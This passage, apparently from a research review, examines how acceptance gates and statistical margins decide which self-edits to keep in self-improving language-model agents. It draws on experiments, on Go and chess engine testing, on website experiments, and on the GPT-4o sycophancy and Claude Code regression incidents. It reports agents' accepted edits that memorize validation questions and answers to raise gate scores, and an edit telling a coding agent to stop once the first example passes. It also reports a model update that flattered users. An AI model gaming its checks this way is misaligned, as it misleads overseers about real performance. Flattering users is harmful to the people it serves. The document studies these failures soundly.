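The size of these gains is uncertain. Wang and colleagues tuned the penalty, the cap and the significance level on held-out data, while keep-if-better has nothing to tune. They do not state the chosen values, the number of runs or the sizes of the validation sets. *GraphSkillEvo* (2026), which splits the data as SkillOpt does, uses only 18 validation tasks for LiveMath and 40 for SpreadsheetBench. If SAGE used equally small sets, its test at the 5% level would need at least 5 net wins on LiveMath, a measured gain of 28 percentage points. Keep-if-better's regression rate of 36.5% with one of the models would mean about two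 broken tasks out of six.

The final tests may have been small as well. For one model, DeepSeek-V4, both gates' scores on four of the benchmarks exactly match whole numbers of tasks out of 82. If each test had 82 tasks, SAGE's advantage was 12 tasks on LiveMath, 10 on OfficeQA, 3 on SpreadsheetBench and 2 on SearchQA. With 20% discordance, the standard deviation of net wins on 82 tasks is about 4, so the first two gains are probably real and the last two could easily be luck. The best evidence for SAGE is that the results favor it with four different models.

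The comparison also changes more than the acceptance rule. SkillOpt stores rejected edits within each pass through the training data and shows them to the model that writes new edits. Yang and colleagues found that removing this memory lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points on three benchmarks. A stricter gate rejects more edits and so gives that model more feedback, which could account for part of SAGE's advantage. If so, the gain might be smaller in a system that doesn't store rejected edits.

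### HarnessEvolve's margin of zero

Jiang and colleagues say the gate in HarnessEvolve requires an improvement on the current batch of tasks, but they set its margin to zero, so a tie is enough. On their batches of 40 tasks, a 5% margin would have required 2 net wins.

HarnessEvolve doubled the accuracy of one agent on questions about telecommunications networks, from 43.4% to 86.9%. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time:

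| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86.9% |
| Without a check for copied answers and too many examples | 80.1% |
| Without grouping errors by cause | 68.6% |
| Without comparing failed attempts with successful ones | 57.8% |

The experiments never removed or varied the performance gate, so they provide no evidence for or against its margin. The two largest drops came from removing parts that help the system write better edits. A score margin can't reliably catch memorized answers. The check for copied answers is another gate, based on an edit's contents instead of its score. It rejects edits that put failed questions and their answers into the agent's files, or that add more than five worked examples.

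### A test of four thresholds

A different system, also called PACE, provides a rare direct test of margin sizes. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), at Amazon, let small language models improve first their own prompts and then the program code around them. The code edits have to pass a gate with a margin of 2 percentage points on a sample of tasks. Using a 9-billion-parameter model, they compared this margin with three alternatives:

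| Required gain in the gate | Final accuracy on MMLU (800 general-knowledge questions) | Final accuracy on IFEval (141 prompts with exact instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 88.3% | 72.3% |
| More than 0 points | 88.8% | 74.6% |
| More than 2 points | 88.9% | 76.1% |
| More than 5 points | 88.9% | 75.2% |

Ling and colleagues conclude that a 2-point margin is the best balance because it rejects noise without blocking moderate gains. The evidence for some gate is fairly good on IFEval, where results with no gate and with the 2-point margin differ by 3.8 points, or about five prompts. The evidence for a 2-point margin over 0 or 5 is weak. On IFEval, the 2-point margin beat the 5-point margin by only 0.9 points, or about one prompt, while final accuracy in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. On MMLU, the three margins are practically tied.

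The three margins may all have been the same gate. According to the appendix, the gate compares the two versions on 12 tasks. Each task is then worth 8.3 points, so "more than 0", "more than 2" and "more than 5" all require one net win. The main text describes samples of varying size, but the 0-point and 2-point margins are still identical on any sample of fewer than 50 tasks, and all three are identical on fewer than 20. If most samples had fewer than 20 tasks, the differences between the last three rows are mainly noise.

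The margin also seems to have rarely mattered. Over three runs on each of four benchmarks with two models, the agents proposed 306 code edits, of which 271 ran without errors. The gate accepted 187 of these and rejected 84. Of the rejected edits, 80 had shown no gain, so keep-if-better would have rejected them too. The 2-point margin could therefore have changed at most four of the 271 decisions.

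An acceptance rate of 69% would be suspicious if most edits were useless, because a gate that requires one net win on 12 tasks with 20% discordance accepts a useless edit 37% of the time. Many of the accepted edits were probably real improvements, because the agents found methods known to work, such as answering a question three times and taking the majority answer. Those methods cost more to run. The final agent used about 3.6 times as many tokens per question as the original on MMLU and 5.1 times as many on IFEval. Ling and colleagues measured token use but set no limit on it. A 2-point margin is far too crude a test of whether a gain is worth several times the running cost.

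## Experiments on how well the final system performs

A gate that accepts fewer bad edits may not produce a better system, because it may also reject the edits that would have helped most, and because later edits can repair earlier mistakes. Two studies from late 2026 compared gates by the system's final score. One found that a statistical gate led to a slightly higher average score than keep-if-better, and the other found no gate that outperformed keep-if-better.

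A system can get worse during a run without the final score showing it. Suppose a system rises from 60% to 70%, drops to 62% after a bad edit and ends at 72%. It gains 12 points overall, but for part of the run users had a version 8 points worse than an earlier one. The largest fall during a run is the biggest drop in score from any version to any later one, which is 8 points in this example.

### TRUST's budget and tolerated loss

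*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a gate called TRUST. Its tolerated loss is 10 points, so a candidate counts as unacceptable only if its true score is at least 10 points below the incumbent's. Its error budget allows, on average, at most 30% of the edits accepted in a run to be unacceptable. Wu and colleagues' shared error budget instead limits the chance of accepting even one bad change. A limit on the share of accepted edits that are unacceptable becomes easier to meet as accepted edits accumulate.

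TRUST bets on each task, as PACE does, and accepts a candidate when the wealth from those bets reaches a threshold. If the 30 rounds share the budget equally, the first round gets 1%, so the wealth must reach 100. The threshold falls to 50 after one acceptance and to 33 after two. A language model uses the history to shift budget towards candidates that look promising. The guarantee does not depend on how well the model does this, but it does depend on an allowance for reused tasks. Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right allowance from data.

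A wealth of 100 is hard to reach on 40 tasks, even with a tolerated loss of 10 points. The test checks whether the candidate is 10 points worse, so a tie counts slightly in the candidate's favour and a win counts much more. The second column below applies TRUST's formula to the first round, assuming right-or-wrong scores, an equal share of the budget and no broken tasks. The other columns give results measured with one model on one benchmark.

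| Tolerated loss | Wins needed on 40 tasks, first round | Final gain | Accepted edits that were not improvements | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 11 | 0 points | none accepted | 0 points |
| 5 points | 8 | 4.9 points | 0% | 0 points |
| 10 points | 5 | 11.6 points | 10% | 0.02 points |
| 15 points | 2 | 11.6 points | 58% | 5.3 points |

Tolerating some loss lowers the required gain from very high to moderate. With a tolerated loss of 10 points, the first accepted candidate still needs a measured gain of about 12.5 points. At 15 points, by the same calculation, a candidate that changes no results would pass once the gate had accepted four others, which helps explain the 58%.

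### Results after 30 rounds

The main trial used three benchmarks (questions whose answers combine information from several documents, reading comprehension and programming) and two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Every gate ran for 30 rounds with each of five random seeds. In each round, a model proposed three edits, and a screening test on 20 earlier tasks selected one. The gate then compared this candidate with the incumbent on up to 40 tasks, drawn from a pool of 200. Gao and colleagues measured true performance on 300 other tasks. The table shows averages across the six combinations of benchmark and model.

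| Gate | Final gain | Accepted edits that were not improvements | Share of improving candidates accepted | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% | 5.0 points |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 points |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% | 0.05 points |
| Shared error budget, Hoeffding bound | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% | 0 points |
| Shared error budget, Bernstein bound | 0 points | none accepted | 0% | 0 points |

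The two gates in the bottom rows follow Wu and colleagues' method. Together they accepted three edits in 60 runs, even though Gao and colleagues set the total chance of error at 50%.

TRUST and PACE clearly accepted fewer bad edits than keep-if-better and had much smaller falls. The evidence on final gain is weaker. TRUST finished ahead of keep-if-better in four of the six combinations, ranging from 4.8 points behind to 7.1 points ahead, and its average lead was 1.2 points with a standard error of about 1.7. TRUST finished ahead of PACE in all six, by 2.4 points on average, probably because TRUST requires fewer wins.

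TRUST rejected about six of every seven improving candidates but matched the final performance of keep-if-better. Weaknesses that Gao and colleagues had planted in the starting agents help explain this. One agent, for example, was instructed to answer every question with the title of the first document shown. Repairing such a fault improves performance enough to pass a strict gate. Keep-if-better also accepted these repairs, along with many smaller improvements, but it accepted harmful edits that undid part of the gain.

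One such edit added an instruction for a programming agent to stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem. On the 40 validation tasks, four scores rose and two fell, so keep-if-better accepted the edit. On the 300 test tasks, the average score dropped from 75.1% to 67.0%. This 8.1-point drop is within the loss TRUST tolerates, so TRUST's guarantee does not cover edits like this one. TRUST had almost no such losses in the trial, but this is an experimental result that does not follow from the proof.

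### Hu and Tang's pre-registered comparison

Hu and Tang wrote down their design and five hypotheses before the first run. Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, producing four candidates per round, and Hu and Tang applied each gate to the best one. Besides keep-if-better, they tried an exact test at the 5% level, the threshold from an earlier section that is calibrated on past changes, and select-then-confirm, which picks the best candidate on half of the tasks and requires it to beat the incumbent on the other half.

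Every run reused one set of 16, 64 or 256 tasks, and a separate set of 600 measured true performance. The model proposing edits received failures only from a third set. Each row below summarizes 32 runs, with eight seeds for each of four combinations of model and task. An edit counts as harmful if it lowered the score on the 600 tasks. Losses smaller than about 1.8 points are within that measurement's error.

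| Gate | Tasks | Edits accepted | Harmful | Lost at least 1.8 points | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 16 | 69 | 28% | 19% | 7.2 points |
| Keep-if-better | 64 | 111 | 31% | 17% | 9.3 points |
| Keep-if-better | 256 | 150 | 33% | 11% | 11.8 points |
| Exact test, 5% level | 16 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 2.0 points |
| Exact test, 5% level | 64 | 28 | 18% | 7% | 7.7 points |
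| Select-then-confirm | 16 | 31 | 16% | 13% | 5.6 points |
| Select-then-confirm | 64 | 60 | 27% | 10% | 8.6 points |
| Calibrated threshold | 16 | 50 | 30% | 28% | 5.0 points |
| Calibrated threshold | 64 | 82 | 30% | 21% | 8.1 points |

No gate had a higher average gain than keep-if-better when both used the same number of tasks. On 16 tasks, the calibrated threshold finished 2.1 points behind, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, with a standard error of 1.2. The exact test did worst on sorting questions by type, where it finished 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger. On 16 tasks, it requires at least 5 wins and no losses, which is a measured gain of 31 points.

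The share of harmful edits predicted the final result poorly. Keep-if-better on 256 tasks had both the highest share and the highest gain. With more tasks, it could detect smaller improvements, and the harmful edits it accepted did less damage. But the averages depend heavily on sorting questions, where keep-if-better with 256 tasks gained 24.2 points with the smaller model and 20.4 with the larger. On bank customers' messages and school mathematics, no gate gained more than 3.1 points at any set size.

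Hu and Tang also tested whether keep-if-better damages a system when there is little to gain, as it did in one of ZayxShawn's experiments. On 16 bank messages, the final instruction scored 0.6 points below the starting one, with a standard error of 0.7, so they found no clear damage.

### How much a winning score overstates the gain

In runs that reused a set of 16 tasks, the final recorded score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 held-out tasks. With 256 reused tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

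Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's curse gives the average overstatement for the best of several candidates on fresh tasks:

overstatement = κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the noise specific to each candidate. The factor κ is the expected value of the highest of several standard normal draws, one per candidate. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

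Suppose s is 4 points and e is 3 points on a set of 100 tasks. The best of four candidates looks 1.03 × 9/5 = 1.9 points better than it is, and the best of sixteen looks 3.2 points better. With only 16 tasks, e rises to 7.5 points, and the best of four looks 6.8 points better than it is.

Accepting only the edits that measure better adds to the bias when most candidates are harmful. Suppose a candidate has a true loss of 4 points, measured with a standard deviation of 4. Its measured effect is right on average over all tests, but keep-if-better accepts it only when measurement error raises the result by more than 4 points. The error in those cases averages 6.1 points, so the accepted edit appears to gain 2.1 points on average while the system actually loses 4.

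Allowing for this filter, Hu and Tang predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points for edits accepted in the first round on 16 tasks, and observed 9.1. Errors were larger for individual tasks. On bank messages, for instance, they predicted 7.0 points and observed 12.9, based on only four edits.

The formula accounts for chance improvements but not for memorization. Gao and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the proposing model saw the same 20 tasks that the gate used. After ten rounds, the score on those tasks rose by 24.4 points, while the score on 100 others fell by 2.2. One accepted edit stored a validation question about a music album together with its answer. The agent then retrieved this entry for other questions containing the word "album", which changed the documents it read, and thirteen test scores fell while none rose.

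### Prompt optimizers and an audit on unseen tasks

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two existing prompt optimizers. GEPA rewrites instructions after examining failures, and MIPROv2 searches among a fixed set of proposed instructions. Both return the version with the best validation score. The table gives average gains in points over five runs.

| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 tasks | True, 16 tasks | Reported, 256 tasks | True, 256 tasks |
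|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, sorting questions | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, school mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, sorting questions | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, bank messages | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

A larger validation set did not improve GEPA's true gain, but it doubled MIPROv2's gain on sorting questions. This is probably because the comparison fixed the number of evaluations for GEPA but the number of trials for MIPROv2. GEPA could therefore try about ten times as many rewrites with the smaller set of 16 tasks, while MIPROv2 ran the same number of trials with either set and used 16 times as many evaluations with the larger one. A team with a fixed budget has to weigh measuring each rewrite more accurately against trying more rewrites.

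The overstatement matters most when little real improvement is left. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from one of its own best programs, with 16 validation tasks. GEPA reported a gain of 25 points on each of the two sorting tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 points for sorting questions and 4.1 for sorting bank messages.

A team can correct the reported gain by scoring the starting version and the current one on tasks that no gate has used. With 64 such tasks, this audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-task run uses to score candidates. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain in those runs was 6.2 points, so an audit of this size cannot reliably confirm an ordinary gain in a single run.

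### A lucky incumbent as a hidden margin

Hu and Tang suggest a reason why keep-if-better does fairly well on a reused set. On the same tasks,

measured gain = true gain + candidate's luck − incumbent's luck

The incumbent passed the gate partly because it was lucky on these tasks. A new candidate without the same luck has to make up the difference to score higher. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in, and it acts as an unintended margin.

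In their measurements for rounds 11 to 20, luck had raised the incumbent's score by an average of 13.6 points on 16 tasks, 7.2 points on 64 and 1.7 points on 256, or about 2, 5 and 4 whole tasks. If later candidates shared none of this luck, keep-if-better would behave like a gate with a count margin of about that size. But candidates are rewrites of the incumbent and probably share some of its luck, so the real margin is likely to be smaller.

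A small experiment on sorting questions fits this explanation. Over three seeds, the keep-if-better rule accepted 16 edits (25% harmful) and gained 21.3 points when it reused the same 64 tasks. With 64 fresh tasks in every round, it accepted 33 edits (39% harmful) and gained 14.4 points. Fresh tasks removed the bias in the incumbent's score, and with it the incumbent's advantage over new edits.

This does not isolate lock-in as the cause. The proposing model in that experiment was given failures from the same tasks that the gate used, and the fresh-task runs had fewer valid candidates per round. Keep-if-better also accepts few late edits simply because few are good. In runs where Hu and Tang checked every candidate, only 2.3% of candidates from rounds 11 to 20 truly gained more than 1.8 points. An incumbent that scored well by luck can also block a better candidate.

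Research on evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes a solution and keeps the better version, describes a similar effect. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes between storing a solution's score and measuring it again at each comparison. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple search methods can cope much better with noise if they keep the stored score. A new measurement can make a good current solution look bad, and a worse candidate then replaces it. A stored score that is too high does less damage, because the search can often find a nearby solution whose true score is that high. The proof concerns simple mathematical problems, so it makes the mechanism plausible for language-model agents but doesn't show how strong it is.

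The hidden margin may also explain why calibrated thresholds helped in single decisions but not in whole runs. On 16 fresh tasks, Hu and Tang's calibrated gate did 0.77 points better per decision than keep-if-better, mainly because it accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Of the edits it accepted, 59% were harmful, about the same share as for keep-if-better. On a reused set, the incumbent's lucky score already blocks many candidates, so an added threshold prevents less harm.

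### Why the studies differ

The other experiments had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found a higher final score with SAGE in all 20 of their comparisons. In *TAME*, a margin of two standard errors on the average score gave a smaller gain than keep-if-better, although keep-if-better used twice as many items to evaluate each edit. The next table compares the results.

| Gate | Tasks per decision | Start of the run | Final gain compared with keep-if-better |
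|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 40, reused | One planted improvement worth over 50 points | Equal with one model; 20 points higher with another, within the noise |
| SAGE | Not stated | Agent skill documents | Higher in all 20 comparisons |
| TRUST | 40, drawn from 200 | Several planted weaknesses | 1.2 points higher on average, within the noise |
| Margin of 2 standard errors | 600, fresh | Generic prompt scoring 39% | 4 points lower |
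| Exact test, select-then-confirm, calibrated threshold | 16, reused | One-sentence instruction | 1.6 to 5.1 points lower on average |

The number of tasks explains part of the difference. A statistical gate on 16 tasks can accept only very large gains, while the 5 wins that TRUST initially requires are achievable on 40 tasks. When Hu and Tang increased the number of tasks from 16 to 64, the exact test's average shortfall fell from 5.1 points to 1.6.

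How well a strict gate performs also depends on the size and timing of the true gains. If one or two edits provide most of the possible improvement, a strict gate can accept those and reject nearly everything else while losing little improvement. The planted faults created this situation for PACE and TRUST. In Hu and Tang's question-sorting runs with Qwen2.5 models, the first round supplied only 38% to 54% of keep-if-better's final gain, and the rest came from later edits that a strict gate often missed.

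A strict gate loses less when good proposals are rare. In Hu and Tang's runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent. On bank messages, where almost no edits helped, the exact test accepted no edits on 16 tasks and finished 0.6 points ahead of the keep-if-better rule.

Keep-if-better may also have been a weaker baseline in the TRUST trial. Gao and colleagues drew 40 tasks from a pool of 200 in every round, so two successive samples shared only about 8 tasks. Most of an incumbent's luck on one sample would not have carried over to the next, which would have reduced the hidden margin. Neither study tested this directly.

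The choice of measure can matter more than any of these. If a team deploys only the last version, a fall that later edits repair doesn't affect its users, and keep-if-better loses little on average in the TRUST trial. If every accepted version goes into use, the relevant comparison is an average largest fall of 5.0 points against 0.05. In *TAME*'s simulations with moderate conflict between categories, keep-if-better let some category fall more than 20 points below its starting score in up to 67% of runs, but the loss remained at the end in at most 5%.

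## Evidence from systems in use

Developers of game-playing programs, websites and language-model products have published some of their deployment rules and the results of using them. These records cover far more decisions than the experiments do. Few of them compare rules, so they are better evidence of which errors occur in practice than of which rule is best.

### Go programs that keep training

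DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Its best network so far generated the games used to train new networks. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that a new network replaced the best one only if it won by a 55% margin. Each test had 400 games, and the new network had to win more than 55% of them, so it needed at least 221 wins.

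These games have no draws, so every game is discordant, and the number of wins has a standard deviation of 10. An equally strong network therefore passes about 2% of the time. Like any fraction margin, the rule would be more lenient on a smaller test. With 100 games, an equally strong network would pass 14% of the time.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, has a much more lenient gate. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a test that a new network passes by winning at least 100 of 200 games. An equally strong network passes 53% of the time, slightly more than half because an even score is enough.

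| Candidate's true win rate | AlphaGo Zero (221 of 400) | KataGo (100 of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 48% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |

A lenient gate suits KataGo because a wrong acceptance does little damage. The accepted network only generates training games, and training continues whichever network is used. Wu's figures work out to about two new candidates an hour, so a slightly weaker network may soon be replaced. Switching networks takes almost no resources, and the average candidate is probably an improvement, since more training usually helps. An earlier section showed that the best margin under these conditions is zero or below. The gate still rejects serious failures, since a network with a true win rate of 40% passes less than 1% of the time.

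A missed gain also does less harm here than it does for an agent that discards rejected edits. If the gate rejects a network with a 52% win rate, the next candidate usually keeps that improvement and adds to it, so the main harm is a delay in getting better training games.

DeepMind later removed the gate in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero updated a single network continually and used each update immediately. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, a score that an equally strong player would reach about 3% of the time. A program can therefore become very strong without a gate, but removing the gate may not have caused the improvement, because the two programs also differed in other ways, such as how they searched for moves and used the symmetry of the board.

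KataGo's documentation likewise lists its gate as optional. Saving computation is a weak reason to drop it, because the test games used only 2 of at most 28 graphics processors in Wu's main run. Leela Zero, another open-source program, kept the 55% standard but reduced the number of test games by stopping early. According to its list of frequently asked questions, it uses a sequential test at 95% confidence, which can end after a few dozen games.

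### Stockfish's sequential tests

Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, have to detect much smaller improvements. Their test compares two hypotheses about a change, one that its true gain is a specified low value and the other that it is a specified high value. After each batch of games, the software updates a running total that measures how much better the high hypothesis fits the results than the low one. It accepts the change if the total reaches 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. These limits give a 5% chance of error if either hypothesis is exactly right.

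Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* says the bounds are in normalized Elo, a measure of playing strength that accounts for the randomness of single games. At Stockfish's current draw rate, a gain of 2 on this scale raises the average score by only about 0.14 percentage points, counting a draw as half a win.

Most changes go through two stages, fast games first and then slower ones, as Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* recommends. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the bounds as 0 and 2 for the first stage and 0.5 and 2.5 for the second. The next table gives the approximate chance of passing, assuming that a change helps equally at both speeds.

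| True gain (normalized Elo) | First stage | Second stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99% | 99% |

This gate almost never accepts a useless change, but it requires many games. The first stage averages about 160,000 games to judge a change with no effect, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates would take about 327,000. Developers of weaker engines usually choose wider bounds, such as 0 and 10, because larger gains are still available to them. Bounds five times as far apart require about a twenty-fifth as many games.

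Changes that simplify the code are tested with different bounds, −1.75 and 0.25. These bounds set a non-inferiority margin, because simpler code is worth having even without a gain in strength. One simplification recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0631* (2026) passed the first stage with 135 more losses than wins in 364,768 games. A change that weakens the engine by 0.75 normalized Elo passes each stage half the time, so a series of simplifications could slowly make it weaker.

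Changes accepted under strict tests still caused a decline. A note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020) reports a negative result from a regression test, which checks for lost playing strength. The developers removed several accepted changes, and the next regression test was neutral. They decided to make the bounds stricter.

A strict margin gives no protection if a team tests one version of a change and deploys another. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026), a developer reversed a change to Stockfish because the tests cited in its support covered different code. The deployed code had passed the slow non-inferiority test but not the fast one. It was also a substantial change, so it should have faced the test for gains.

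### False discoveries on websites

Websites test changes by showing the old version to some users and the new one to others. Berman and Van den Bulte analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 such experiments on a commercial platform. They estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. Between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false discoveries, as were between 28% and 37% of those significant at the 10% level.

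These percentages cover significant losses as well as gains, but a company normally launches only the changes that showed gains. If harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones, the share of useless changes among launches would be higher than these percentages. The experiments are also old; MarketerHire, a marketing company, dates them to 2014.

Berman and colleagues estimated that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test as soon as a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among those experiments, stopping this way raised the share of false discoveries from 33% to 40%. Stockfish's limits account for repeated checks of the results, which an ordinary significance test does not.

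The estimates also suggest that the tests missed roughly half to two thirds of the real effects. Of 100 changes, 70 have no effect, and about 3.5 of those are significant at the 5% level by chance. If those 3.5 make up 18% to 25% of all significant results, then 10 to 16 of the 30 real effects were significant.

### Measured gains and the total effect of launches

A company that adds up the measured gains of everything it launched will usually overestimate its progress. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied how to estimate this bias. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that running more experiments does not remove the bias, because each experiment still has a limited sample.

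In a simple model with the error rates that Berman and Van den Bulte found, a company overestimates the total gain from its launches by 38%. The company tests 100 changes, of which 70 have no effect. The other 30 have true effects with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and each test has a standard error of 1 point. The company launches every change with a significant gain at the 5% level. On average it launches about 8.5 changes, of which 1.8 (21%) have no effect. The measured gains of the launched changes add up to 27.5 points, but the true total is 19.9.

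Berman recommends testing in two stages, according to MarketerHire. In the model, a second test of the same size would remove almost all the useless launches, but it would also reject about 2 of the 6.7 real effects that passed the first. A company could instead correct its estimate of the total gain without rejecting any launches. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, proves that the sum of Bayesian estimates, which shrink each measured gain, is unbiased if the company's assumptions about the distribution of effects are right.

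A company can check the combined effect of its launches directly by keeping some users, called a holdout group, on the old version for months and comparing them with users who received every launch. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports cases in which changes that tested well individually had a negative effect together. It is more likely that some changes interfered with one another or that their effects changed over time than that luck alone was responsible, since luck would rarely produce such a result if the launches had passed significance tests. Requiring a larger improvement in each separate test would not reliably prevent either problem.

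### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described a similar combination of changes after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began a full rollback on April 28, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

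To decide whether to launch the model, OpenAI evaluated its mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and ran safety tests that mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also tried the model with a small number of users and recorded their ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The results generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

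OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its deployment process. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

A larger margin on the existing measures would probably not have helped. The update's training rewarded answers that users rated highly, and the trial counted the same kind of ratings. Flattery could therefore raise the measured gain, and a higher threshold might have favored a more flattering candidate. OpenAI does not give the size of the gains, but a margin high enough to block this update would also have blocked most good ones. A separate limit on sycophantic answers would have targeted the fault directly.

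OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would block launches over behavior problems even when the metrics look good. Giving expert testers more influence might have stopped this update, but it could also block good updates that raise similar doubts. OpenAI's account does not include a figure for how often testers doubt good updates.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes made in March and April 2026. Each was meant to make the agent faster or its answers shorter, so the gate needed to limit the loss of quality rather than require an improvement.

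| Change | In use | What the tests found | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower quality, much less delay | How strongly users would prefer quality |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | No fault in code reviews, automated tests or staff use | A bug in sessions idle for over an hour |
| Limits on the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | No loss on the evaluations used | A 3% drop on a broader set of evaluations |

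A stricter limit on lost quality could have blocked the first change, because Anthropic had measured a loss and accepted it in exchange for speed. It later called this the wrong tradeoff. The difficulty was deciding how much quality to give up for a shorter wait, and more test tasks would not have settled that.

No margin would have caught the second change. The agent was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour or more, but it kept doing so on every later turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. A test without such a pause would not have revealed the bug, however many tasks it had. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code with enough context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

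The third change added an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing showed no loss. Anthropic found the 3% drop only after the complaints, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran more evaluations. The drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

Requiring a clear gain in quality would have blocked the third change, but it would also block nearly every change meant only to save time or words. A tighter limit on losses would not have helped, because the evaluations showed no loss. If the 3% drop means 3 percentage points, and one version passes where the other fails on 20% of tasks, a test at the 5% level needs about 1,400 tasks to detect the drop with 80% power. With 500 tasks, the test would miss it more than half the time. The kind of task also matters,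 since InfoQ (2026) attributes the failure to an evaluation suite that was too narrow.

User complaints were also slow to reveal the problem. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent. InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, in which she found that the agent had shifted from studying code first to editing it first. Such records can reveal a change in behavior that does not show up in a success rate, although comparing them over time cannot by itself identify the cause.

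Anthropic's planned remedies are mostly wider testing and slower release. It said it would test every change to the system prompt on a broad suite and have more staff use the public version. Changes that might reduce quality would also go through a waiting period and a gradual rollout, which limits how many users are affected while problems are being found.

### Why missed gains stay mostly invisible

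All these incidents are false deployments. Users cannot complain about a good update they never received, so published accounts of failures give teams many reasons to make a gate stricter and few to make it more lenient. Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's includes an estimate of how many useful changes the new checks will reject.

Stockfish is a rare case in which some changes are almost certainly improvements, because they make the engine calculate faster without altering its decisions. Stockfish's *Useful data* gives the chance that such a change passes under an older set of bounds. To have an even chance of passing, a speedup had to be 0.24% in the fast games and 0.70% in the slow games. By the same formulas, a 0.24% speedup would pass both the fast and slow stages only about 4% of the time.

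On websites, missed gains have to be estimated with a model. In the example with 100 changes, 15 are true improvements, and the company launches fewer than 7 of them. The rejected improvements are mostly small, but together they account for about 30% of the available gain. The company's launch records would not show this loss, and neither would a holdout group, which measures only the effect of launched changes.

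To measure the loss from rejecting changes, a team has to test some of them again on fresh tasks. The original scores are not enough because the winner's curse works in reverse for rejected changes, making their measured gains too low on average.

The most informative rejected candidates are those that beat the incumbent but fell short of the margin. Suppose a team retests 25 of them, each on a separate set of 400 new tasks, and each candidate's result differs from the incumbent's on 20% of tasks. The standard error of the measured gain is about 2.2 points for a single candidate but only 0.45 points for the average of all 25. If their average true gain is clearly large enough to justify a deployment, the margin is too high.
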